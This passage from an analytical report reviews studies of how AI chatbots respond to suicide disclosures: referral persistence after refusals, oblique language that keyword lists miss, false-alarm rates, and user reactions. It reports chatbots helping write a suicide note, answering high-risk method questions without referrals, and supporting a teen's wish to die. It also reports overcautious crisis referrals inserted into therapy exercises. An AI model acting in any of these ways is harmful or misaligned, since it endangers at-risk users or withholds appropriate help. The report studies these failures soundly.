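The researchers changed the subject as soon as a referral disappeared, so the percentages for Claude Opus 5.5 describe almost exactly one reply per conversation. They can't show whether Claude would have returned to the referral two messages later if the user had kept talking about suicide. A score of 0.01 therefore shows only how quickly the referral disappeared. Claude did return to the referral in 76 percent of conversations after the topic changed, compared with 1.3 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

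The simulated user also ignored all but one of the safety questions across the 2,550 conversations. A real person might have answered, and the answer should determine what the chatbot does next. The audit can't show whether a chatbot would offer the referral again after a user said "no, I'm not safe."

Severity made some difference, but much less than which chatbot the user had. Chatbots kept giving the referral through an average of 3.01 refusals after passive ideation and 4.27 after a statement of intent. They returned to it after the topic change in 40.0 percent of conversations about passive ideation and 68.4 percent of those about intent. A user who says they are about to act might reasonably expect a bigger change than one extra reminder.

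### Newer versions and missing safeguards

The audit included five pairs of consecutive versions, and in every pair the newer one persisted less. The drop was large only in OpenAI's two model lines, where average persistence fell by about half. GPT-5.6 Luna still recommended help after all ten refusals in 66.0 percent of conversations, compared with 20.7 percent for GPT-6 Luna. The two Claude lines started near zero and had little room to fall. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, or from 10.00 to 9.75 when the researchers excluded conversations that ended on an empty reply. The trend is therefore weaker than a decline in all five pairs suggests, though in four of them the newer version also asked about barriers less often.

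Models have improved in other respects. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations that the nonprofit Transluce simulated with dozens of models. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most would still help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. A new version can evidently be safer on one of these measures and worse on another.

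Nepal and colleagues also found that less persistent chatbots more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). A distressed person could take such a reply as permission to tell nobody else. But of the ten behaviours the researchers kept for analysis, this was the one on which the coding model and a human coder agreed least. In a sample of 200 replies, the study's coding model found it in 35 percent, while Claude Opus 5, using the same instructions, found it in 14.5 percent of those it could code. The two models' rankings of the chatbots matched only moderately. The correlation may be real, but its exact strength depends on which model codes the replies.

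These results cover only the text the models wrote. The researchers used a developer interface with no system prompt, so the tests excluded Claude's banner, ChatGPT's "Help is available" message and Gemini's card. These could keep a helpline number on the screen after the model has stopped mentioning one. If Gemini's card stays available for the rest of the conversation, as Google has promised, the model also has less reason to repeat the same advice in ten consecutive replies.

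No people took part in the audit, so it can't show which chatbot would have led more people to call. Every chatbot also received the same refusals, whereas real people soften, change their minds or explain themselves.

### What people in a crisis did next

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis to write about the occasion they remembered best. They recruited the participants through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. About two-thirds of the participants had used ChatGPT.

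The crises respondents described included conflict with someone close to them (40 percent), an existing condition getting worse (28 percent) and feeling overwhelmed by life in general (25 percent). Only four people said active suicidal thoughts led them to the chatbot, so the results provide little evidence about people in immediate danger.

They chose a chatbot mostly to avoid talking to people. A third feared that others would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. Another third had no professional or friend available at the time, including some people with a regular therapist. One respondent could turn only to a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. The fear of being a burden is particularly important because, in the interpersonal theory of suicide, feeling like a burden contributes to suicide risk. A person who feels that way may find it easier to talk to software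 because, as one respondent put it, it "doesn't have to hold a burden".

Helplines held little appeal for this group. Twenty-eight of the 53 people had never tried one, and only three of the other 25 said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline after the conversation they described, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One person who kept getting that advice became frustrated and went to sleep.

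Ajmani and colleagues' sample is too small to support their conclusion that referrals from chatbots do not lead people to helplines. If a chatbot had referred all 53 people, and 3 percent of people call after a referral, a group of this size would contain no callers about one time in five. For comparison, the American search advertisement produced calls from 0.6 percent of its displays. The survey is evidence against high uptake, at least among people who already prefer chatbots.

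Respondents often took other useful steps. After the conversation, 22 percent used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care, 18 percent talked to a friend or relative, and 16 percent went to sleep. One person, who described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge", calmed down enough overnight to call their therapist in the morning.

It is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed to this help-seeking, because the survey had no comparison group and some of these people would have called a friend or a therapist anyway. Four in five respondents were satisfied with the conversation, but people with worse experiences may not have wanted to spend 45 minutes writing about them. Half of the paper's ten authors work at Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot. Still, the survey shows that counting only calls to 988 would miss several kinds of help-seeking,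 including the kinds these respondents preferred.

### Whether chatbots replace other people

Declining a chatbot's referral does less harm if the user also confides in friends and doctors. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. On average, they said they were less likely to turn to a chatbot than to professionals or people they knew.

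People more inclined to use a chatbot were neither more nor less inclined to seek help from those other sources, but they were more inclined to use anonymous sources online. After Heo and colleagues adjusted for people's general tendency to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner. People with more severe anxiety were more inclined to use a chatbot.

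The negative link with friends fits the worry that chatbots replace people, but the positive link with partners doesn't. With 58 participants and several comparisons, either link could be due to chance. The study measured intentions only once, so it can't show whether chatbots draw people away from their friends or whether people turn to chatbots because they have few friends to confide in.

The pattern may predate chatbots. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* summarises a survey of 290 adults from 27 countries. Those who had gone online for suicide-related reasons were at higher risk than the others, felt less supported by their families and were less likely to seek help offline. A chatbot therefore probably reaches many people who had already stopped asking others for help, which makes an effective referral more valuable and harder to achieve.

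### How hard a chatbot should press

Nobody has tested what a chatbot should do after a refusal, and experts give conflicting advice. Pichowicz wants the chatbot to redirect the person bluntly by saying, "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately." A chatbot can't see the person or sit with them until the danger passes, and a wrong phone number or a soothing reply may leave them feeling safer than they are. Help negation also supports repeating the offer, because if severe symptoms make people refuse, a chatbot that accepts the first "no" stops offering the referral to those who may need it most.

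One widely reported death suggests that good advice is not enough if the user doesn't act on it. Speaking of Suicide (2025) recounts that ChatGPT advised a young woman named Sophie to make a safety plan, see a professional and confide in people she loved. It also helped her write a suicide note. The headline of Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that she didn't confide in anyone else. Helping with the note was a clearer failure than not being more insistent, since a more insistent chatbot might have changed the outcome or might have led her to stop using it.

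Critics argue that a referral can feel like a dismissal. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, told Crisis Now that chatbots usually answer a suicidal user with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Ateev Mehrotra, a health policy researcher, complained to Fortune (2025) that most chatbots "put it right back on the person". Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that people may feel abandoned and be discouraged from seeking further help if a chatbot withdraws from the conversation.

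These critics object to referrals that end the conversation, but current models rarely end it that way. In the September audit, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82 percent of their replies to refusals. The risk with most models is now closer to the opposite, that a chatbot is pleasant to keep talking to and never mentions anyone else again. The criticism still applies to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which offered to continue in fewer than 1 percent of such replies.

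Gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to respond to someone who may be suicidal, is one possible model for staying engaged without dropping the referral. In one common programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, the trainee asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and then connects them to it. Persuading includes finding out what is stopping them and trying to address it. Gemini 3.7 Flash refers without asking about suicide, Claude Opus 5.5 asks but stops referring, and almost no chatbot does much persuading.

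The audit's scripted refusals included reasons that a friend would probably follow up on, such as "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this" and a complaint that nobody would understand. In some replies, the chatbot guessed at the user's reason and responded to it, for instance by mentioning that a hotline is free and confidential, but in very few did it ask. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 asked most often, and they were also quick to drop the referral. Three chatbots that almost never dropped it wrote about half of the 8,818 replies used to calculate the 2.0 percent figure.

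Ajmani and colleagues propose a similar approach, which they call bridging. The chatbot helps the user think of one person to contact and work out what to say, instead of repeating a phone number. This suits the reasons their respondents gave, since someone who fears judgement may need the right listener more than they need the number. It also makes use of the chatbot's popularity, because the user practises where they are already willing to talk.

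Asking users why they declined a referral and addressing their reasons is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. This approach seemed to raise uptake in the first Koko trial, but the Dutch trial found no gain from tailored replies. Neither trial took place in a conversation with a modern chatbot, which can respond to the reason a person gives instead of offering a menu of five reasons.

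A chatbot company could run the missing experiment without withholding a helpline number from anyone. Every user would get the usual referral, and only those who declined it would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The chatbot would repeat the referral to the first group, ask the second about safety and keep talking, and ask the third what was putting them off. The next day it could ask all three groups whether they had talked to anybody, including friends and family. Ajmani and colleagues warn that bridging may be unsuitable when someone needs help at once, so an ethics committee would probably exclude users who say they are about to act, even though a wrong guess about whether to persist with the referral could harm them most.

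## Distress that keyword matching misses

Many people in distress use oblique language, which expresses distress or intent without the explicit words for suicide and self-harm. A keyword trigger is likely to miss them. A person at risk who isn't flagged sees no referral, so improving the referral or the crisis line wouldn't help them.

### Types of oblique language

Some messages state the danger plainly but use words that aren't on the keyword list, most obviously euphemisms and slang. This is especially true of young people, whose vocabulary changes quickly. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,003 test messages, mostly from Singaporean sources, and asked ten local mental health experts to review the categories used to label them. The experts pointed to several recent slang terms for suicide and self-harm. Developers can add each term once they learn of it, but they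 will always be behind current usage, and some slang also has innocent meanings.

Keyword matching misses even more distress in other languages and dialects. A translated English list leaves out idioms that have no English equivalent, and it can fail when people switch languages mid-sentence, as many do. In the 2021 audit, Google's notice never appeared for Telugu searches.

Passive wishes to die are harder to cover with a keyword list. Someone can say they would rather not be alive without mentioning any act, in words that also appear in conversations about sleep, work or family. The user in the earlier example, who thinks their family would be better off without them, uses only everyday words.

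The same factual question could come from a student, a worried parent or someone planning suicide, and only the rest of the conversation can show which.

A keyword trigger can't identify whose distress a message describes. It will fire if a character in a story uses a listed phrase, whether or not the writer is in distress. Most people who write about a friend or a character are writing about someone else, but a few may find it easier to describe themselves that way. A developer who exempts fiction to reduce false alarms will miss any who do so through a character.

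Finally, risk can build over many messages, none of which is alarming alone. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describe indirect and gradual disclosure as typical of adolescents. They cite a test in which a fictional teenage girl spoke euphemistically of dying so that she could be with her AI friends. Of the chatbots tested, 30 percent supported the idea.

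A longer keyword list would catch more slang, more translations and some passive wishes to die. It would help little with a factual question or a gradual decline, because no phrase in the message reveals the distress. More sophisticated software can have similar trouble. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a review which found that most automated methods detect explicit posts but fail on indirect ones.

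### A short word list and 15 disclosures

The audit of refusals in the previous section provides 15 disclosures for testing a word list. Suppose a developer's software flags a message only if it contains one of four exact phrases: "suicide", "kill myself", "end my life" or "want to die".

| Severity of disclosure | Number | Flagged by the list | Flagged if the list adds "killing myself" |
|---|---|---|---|
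| Passive ideation | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Active ideation | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Intent | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 6 |

The list flags four of the 15. It misses two only because the verb form differs, since "killing myself" does not match "kill myself". Exact matching would need a much longer list to do equally well in languages whose verbs have many more forms than English verbs.

The longer list still misses nine disclosures. Four use common expressions for suicide that any careful developer would include, and the other five are the passive wishes. Adding the word "dead" would catch two of those five, but it would also flag a user who mentions a dead phone battery. If the software matched the letters inside longer words, it would flag "deadline" too.

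This example shows how keyword matching can miss distress, but it doesn't test a real product. Real lists can be far longer; Tumblr's had more than 1,300 keywords. Researchers also adapted the disclosures from a clinical scale rather than sampling what users write, so four out of 15 is not an estimate of any list's sensitivity.

All 15 disclosures would be clear to a human reader, and the chatbots in the audit nearly always gave a referral in their first reply. Even if every exception had followed the same disclosure, the chatbots would still have given an immediate referral for it about 95 percent of the time. Current language models evidently handle changes in wording, but messages whose meaning depends on context are a harder test.

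### A job loss and a veiled question

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote a message in which the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. Neither part contains a word that a keyword list would normally include. The researchers judged a reply inappropriate if it supplied the information.

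Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier. They gave the models a system prompt, based on clinical guidelines, that described how a good therapist behaves. Even so, only about 80 percent of the replies to messages suggesting suicidal thoughts were appropriate. Across those messages and others about delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder, every model scored below 80 percent, while sixteen human therapists scored 93 percent.

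In one test, Moore and colleagues put the message after part of a real therapy transcript. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then answered the question. An audit that counted only referrals would record that reply as a success. Two of five chatbots sold or offered as therapists also answered the question, though each was tested only once.

The newer Llama models did much better than the oldest one, but the larger ones did not do significantly better than the smaller ones. In fact, the largest Llama model answered the job-loss question and the smaller ones did not.

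The study included only two messages about suicide, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about veiled questions in general. The researchers also acknowledge that a question inserted into the middle of someone else's therapy session may have seemed out of place. Asking the same question without mentioning the job loss would help show whether a model had connected the two or was just responding cautiously to the subject.

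### Thirty questions, asked 100 times each

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues used a wider range of questions. They asked 13 clinicians to rate 30 questions about suicide by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, as Petrova (2025) describes in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. They ran the tests in October 2024 on ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*.

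The chatbots mostly handled the highest- and lowest-risk questions as the clinicians would have wanted. None gave a direct answer to a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones directly, but Gemini did so only a quarter of the time. Their answers to the questions in between showed little pattern. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78 percent of high-risk questions and 73 percent of low-risk ones. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, the chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to answer low-, medium- or high-risk questions directly than very-low-risk ones.

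Only five of the 30 questions were high-risk and five low-risk, so if a chatbot switched from always answering one of them to never answering it, its answer rate for that risk level would fall by 20 percentage points. ChatGPT's 5-point gap is equivalent to a change in a quarter of its responses to one question. Asking a question 100 times shows how consistent a chatbot is, but it doesn't make up for having only five questions at each of these risk levels.

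The ratings also don't measure how likely the person asking is to be suicidal. One question comes from a user who reports suicidal thoughts and wants advice. Clinicians rated it medium risk, presumably because an answer is more likely to help than to harm.

The invented word list would flag 19 of the 30 questions. Those 19 include all four very-low-risk questions, which are about statistics and policy, but only four of the six very-high-risk ones. The list would also miss the user who reports suicidal thoughts, because "suicidal" does not contain "suicide". On these questions, the list detects the subject of suicide better than it detects danger. Petrova notes that McBain and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the chatbots, which may have refused some questions because they contained particular words.

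### The same questions in 2026

A team that includes McBain repeated the test in March 2026 with five newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). They asked each question 100 times through the developer interface and 100 times through the consumer website.

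The table shows the percentage of direct answers from the three chatbots in both studies. The 2026 percentages are calculated from the results for individual questions.

| Chatbot and risk level | Developer interface, 2024 | Developer interface, 2026 | Consumer website, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, high | 78 | 61 | 41 |
| Claude, high | 69 | 95 | 61 |
| Gemini, high | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| ChatGPT, very high | 0 | 0.2 | 6 |
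| Claude, very high | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini, very high | 0 | 16 | 14 |

The newer models were not reliably more cautious. Through the developer interface, ChatGPT answered fewer high-risk questions than before, but Claude and Gemini answered more, including some very-high-risk questions that their predecessors had always refused. On the consumer website, however, Claude answered none of the very-high-risk questions. An app built on the developer interface would lack the website's protection unless its developer added something similar.

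Differences between the two studies may explain part of the change. For instance, GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, and people coded the replies in 2024, while a language model coded them in 2026. Direct answers are also not always harmful, and Cantor and colleagues did not grade how dangerous each one was.

A chatbot can also answer a question and give a crisis referral in the same reply. Of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions, 67.5 percent included a referral. The other 32.5 percent gave the information without one. Omitting the referral is a clearer failure than answering directly, because a referral is very easy to add.

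### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A chatbot may fail to detect the risk in oblique language, or it may detect the risk and not act on it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second problem in *Between Help and Harm*. They collected 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and had a language model sort them into six types of crisis or "no crisis". Five chatbots then replied to each message three times, and the same language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

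The chatbots generally responded well to explicit disclosures. They were more likely to give a neutral, technically accurate answer when a user asked for information that could be used for self-harm, even though language models could label the same message as a crisis. A model that can classify a message correctly when instructed to look for danger may not check for it when a user simply asks a question.

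The researchers based this finding on their reading of the replies. They grouped their scores by type of crisis, not by whether messages were explicit or indirect, so the scores don't show how much worse the chatbots did with indirect messages. In Common Sense Media's tests of Google's AI Overview, the gap between explicit and indirect messages was about 20 percentage points.

Among OpenAI's models, newer ones did better. GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, averaged 4.94 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. But Grok 4 Fast is slightly newer than GPT-5 nano, and 6.4 percent of its replies to messages about suicidal thoughts were harmful, compared with 0.35 percent for GPT-5 nano. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored well, and Llama 4 Scout fell in between. A developer's approach to safety evidently matters at least as much as the model's age.

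*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from searches that ended in December 2025. Chatbots did worst when a disclosure was ambiguous or moderate, and they often failed to recognise implicit risk or direct the user to human help. Many gave a referral only after several messages.

The review found that no chatbot advised users, without prompting, to limit their access to means of self-harm, but in September 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did so in nearly all its replies to refusals. The review's finding about ambiguous disclosures may also be out of date.

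Tests of longer conversations with newer models are more encouraging. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in conversations of up to 20 turns with a simulated user. In most of the 200 scenarios, the user faced a risk such as suicide, self-harm or domestic violence, which could emerge indirectly or grow over time. Across all the configurations tested, the average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, which includes asking about it. Scores for exploring the risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

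These averages combine direct and indirect disclosures, and a user who only hints at first may have said much more by the twentieth turn, so the averages don't prove that newer models catch early hints. Still, they suggest that failing to ask is now a bigger problem than failing to notice that something is wrong. This matters when users speak indirectly, because a direct question is often the only way to find out what they meant.

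### Why true sensitivity is hard to measure

These percentages don't measure the sensitivity of any chatbot's detection system among real users. Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the helpline Crisis Text Line, write that research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots is "virtually nonexistent". The studies they reviewed used simulated disclosures, and none examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

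When a detector is tested on simulated messages, its measured sensitivity depends on the mix of explicit and oblique disclosures the test's designers chose. For example, a detector that caught 95 percent of explicit disclosures and 40 percent of oblique ones would have a sensitivity of 84 percent if four-fifths of the disclosures were explicit, but 51 percent if only one-fifth were. Nobody knows which mix is closer to what chatbot users write.

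Sensitivity is hard to measure in real conversations because researchers must count the people the system missed, and those people are seldom followed up. Koko, for example, asked the users it had flagged whether they were in crisis. Their answers could reveal false positives, but nobody asked the users the classifier had not flagged.

An operator could have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample would need to be large. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, the system flagged 900 of the 1,000 people at risk and missed the other 100, who were among 94,150 unflagged users. A sample of 1,000 unflagged users would include about one of those 100 on average. The clinicians could easily find none, one or two by chance, and the estimated sensitivity would then be 100, 91 or 83 percent.

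The clinicians would also have to agree on whom to count. In the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, four experts labelled 206 messages, and each pair agreed on 58 to 72 percent of them. They disagreed mostly about whether anxiety amounted to a crisis, and much less about suicidal thoughts. The severity of suicide risk is harder to agree on. In the study by Vowels and colleagues, pairs of clinicians who rated the same conversation chose the same risk level 65.7 percent of the time. The sensitivity of a system that shows a referral only above a certain level of risk would therefore depend on which clinician set the standard.

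Tan and colleagues preserved such disagreements instead of averaging them out. Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 messages for the user's intent, the purpose of the message and the best response. Two people in the same profession shared only about half their labels. The researchers then built an automated judge to imitate each practitioner. The share of replies from GPT-5.6 Terra that fully met the standard ranged from 64.8 to 90.5 percent when the three judges imitating peer-support workers assessed the same set, partly because some standards were stricter than others.

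Even perfect agreement would miss people who never express any risk. *Two-Stage Voting* cites a 2003 study by Busch and colleagues in which 78 percent of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. Some may have been hiding their intentions, and others may not have had suicidal thoughts at the time. People may be more open with a chatbot than with a clinician who could keep them in hospital, so the figure can't be applied directly to chatbots.

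Sensitivity measured only among people who say something detectable overstates the share of all people at risk whom a system can find. In the invented example of 10,000 chatbot users at risk, a detector that caught 90 percent of those who expressed their risk found 54 percent of the whole group.

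## False alarms, repetition and habituation

Suicidal crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct ones, and some people will get false alarms repeatedly.

### Twenty-one false alarms for each correct one

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026). At the same rate, about 1.35 million people would show such signs each week. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), calls such cases "uncommon" but gives no new estimate.

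The classifier in the first Koko trial had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.98. If a detector with those figures screened a million ChatGPT users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows explicit signs | 960 | 540 | 1,500 |
| Does not | 19,970 | 978,530 | 998,500 |

The positive predictive value is about 4.6 percent (960 out of 20,930). The detector wrongly flags only 2 percent of the people who show no signs, but they outnumber the people who do show signs by 666 to 1. Across 900 million users, it would produce about 18 million false alarms a week.

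Higher sensitivity would not solve this problem. If a detector caught all 1,500 people but still had a specificity of 0.98, only 7 percent of its flags would be correct. The original detector's specificity would have to rise to about 0.999 for half of its flags to be correct.

False positives could inflate the 0.15 percent estimate. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one user in every 1,000, those errors would add 0.1 percentage points. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

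### Why Koko reported 90 percent

Jaroszewski and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 0.90 for the same classifier. The difference comes from how common crises were in their test sample. If *p* is the share of test posts that were crises, then:

0.64*p* ÷ [0.64*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)] = 0.90

Solving this gives a *p* of about 0.22, so roughly 22 percent of the test posts were crises. The earlier estimate of one post in six came from the classifier's published accuracy and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged posts that were not crises), which imply 15 to 17 percent. Rounding can explain most of the gap, because a specificity of 98.5 percent instead of 98 would lower the 22 percent estimate to about 17.

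Koko's live service probably had a lower rate of crises than the test sample. The system flagged 5.4 percent of the users who posted. If the classifier performed as it had in the test, about 65 percent of those flags would have been correct. That is close to the 65.5 percent of flagged users who agreed they were in crisis, but the match may be partly coincidental because human moderators also reviewed the less certain posts.

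Of the other flagged users, 281 said the software had misjudged them and 264 said they had been writing about somebody else. The researchers had expected the classifier to be wrong about 9.5 percent of flagged users, but 17.8 percent said it was wrong about them. Some of those people may have denied a real crisis, so a user's answer is not proof that an alarm was false.

The 4.6 percent figure is not a prediction for ChatGPT, because the two sources count different things. OpenAI counted people who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent within a week. Koko's coders labelled individual posts, and their definition of a crisis included danger from another person's abuse.

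OpenAI's estimate for single messages, which is a closer match in one respect, is that about 0.05 percent contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, Koko's classifier would correctly flag 320 of a million messages and wrongly flag 19,990, for a positive predictive value of 1.6 percent.

False alarms also accumulate when software checks every message. If each harmless message had an independent 2 percent chance of triggering a referral, a person who sent 50 of them would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one. In practice the errors would cluster, because the same kind of message tends to trigger the detector each time. A crime novelist or someone grieving for a relative who died by suicide might see a referral every day while most users never see one.

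### How people stop responding

Repeated referrals can lose their effect in several ways, and each would appear differently in people's behaviour.

| Reaction | What happens | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A person's response weakens with repeated exposure | Attention falls from one display to the next, then recovers after a long break or a change in appearance |
| Banner blindness | People skip anything that looks like an advertisement | They miss the referral the first time they see it, but notice the same words inside the chatbot's reply |
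| Alert fatigue | Frequent irrelevant alerts teach people to dismiss alerts in general | They dismiss even an unfamiliar alert, and do so more often when recent ones have been wrong |
| Reactance | People resist a message that makes them feel pushed | They read the referral and get annoyed, and firmer wording makes them more likely to refuse |

It matters which of these reactions a user is having, because a remedy for one can fail to help with another or make it worse. Moving the number from a banner into the chatbot's reply might overcome banner blindness but could increase reactance in someone who has already declined. A new colour might reduce habituation but do nothing for a user who has learned that the referrals are usually irrelevant.

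A fall in clicks or calls does not prove habituation. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who see a referral several times, 100 have a 50 percent chance of calling each time until they call, and the other 900 never call. On average, the first referral would lead to 50 calls and the second to 25, even though the people who had not yet called were as likely to call as before.

| Display | People who have not yet called | New callers | Share who call |
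|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Second | 950 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Third | 925 | about 12 | 1.3% |

The response rate falls by almost three-quarters because the people most willing to call have left the group, not because anyone's response has weakened. Repeating the referral has also raised the number of callers from 50 to about 87. To measure habituation, a company would have to randomise how many referrals people see and then compare how the groups respond to the next one.

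Computer security warnings and the alerts that hospital software shows doctors are useful comparisons up to a point. In both settings, people can repeatedly see similar messages while trying to do something else, and many of the messages turn out not to matter. A chatbot user who gets frequent false alarms is in a similar position and will probably start paying less attention too.

But a rate of decline measured among doctors or computer users would be a poor estimate of the rate for crisis referrals. A doctor may see alerts throughout every shift, whereas 98 percent of the people in the million-user example see no referral at all. A doctor's alert is usually about a patient, while a crisis referral is about the reader, who may find it comforting or insulting. Someone who ignores 988 several times may also remember the number later during a bad month, so a fall in clicks could overstate the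 loss of effect.

The earlier study of ResourceBot offers a little evidence about repeated crisis referrals. Recipients got the tool about six times each, on average, and still opened it most of the time. But they were taking part in research, and their use of crisis services was already zero in the hourly follow-ups, so the study could hardly have detected a decline.

### Crisis numbers during therapy exercises

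A referral can be a false alarm because the software misclassifies what the user is doing. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress it causes, in order to learn that they can bear it. A therapist who keeps calming the patient down, or changes the subject to emergency services, can interfere with this learning.

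In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated therapy sessions of this kind. In one, the client was reliving a car crash. The reference reply only asked the client to rate their distress. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to notice their feet on the floor and take a slow breath, then suggested a crisis line or emergency services if they could not keep themselves safe.

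Three other language models judged the replies. Among the replies they considered therapeutically inappropriate, they identified 274 cases in which a model had inserted crisis resources where they did not belong:

- Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 139;
- Qwen 3.5 122B, 83;
- GPT-OSS-20B, 50;
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.

These appear to be counts of judgements, so a reply that all three judges objected to would count three times. Gemini's 139 could therefore come from as few as 47 of its 250 replies. The judges were unanimous about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate only 53 percent of the time.

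No patients took part in the study, so Suhas BN and colleagues infer the harm of referrals from how the therapy is supposed to work. That inference is reasonable when a therapist is supervising the exercise. But someone who tries it alone at home with a chatbot has no therapist to turn to, so mentioning a crisis line might be sensible.

The researchers attribute the misplaced referrals to safety training, but they compared finished models, not the same model before and after such training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only two of the 274 cases, which suggests that a developer can train a model for safety without producing this behaviour. But in a different therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy, the model's score for keeping safety language from interfering fell from 0.99 to 0.61 when the researchers made the client's thoughts more severe.

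### How users experience being redirected

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. They studied refusals, defined broadly as any failure to engage with a request in the way the user expected. Many of these refusals ended with advice to seek professional help.

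In the survey, participants read examples of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. Participants expected refusals to be better in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the examples came from news reports and Reddit posts, which overrepresent bad experiences.

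One interviewee was chatting about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot told him it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He already knew he could, and he found the advice "infantilizing". He also began to wonder what the system would do with the information he had given it. His reaction sounds like reactance, and if it makes people more guarded, a false alarm now could make a real crisis harder to detect later.

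Another user said that a gentle redirection can work on newcomers, but that with repetition regular users learn to recognise the "boilerplate language" even when the chatbot works it into a longer reply. She came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. Her reaction was almost the reverse of habituation, since she noticed the stock phrases more over time.

She also objected to 988 in particular. She feared that an unnecessary call could bring the police to her door, and the service had checked her location during an earlier contact, which she considered an invasion of privacy. Showing the number repeatedly is unlikely to make it more appealing to someone with that experience.

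One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT redirected him to crisis support, but later decided that it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice more easily than many people. His account is a reason not to treat immediate annoyance as proof that a referral failed.

The professionals generally supported referrals, although one said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two services the person would be more likely to use, so that they still had a choice.

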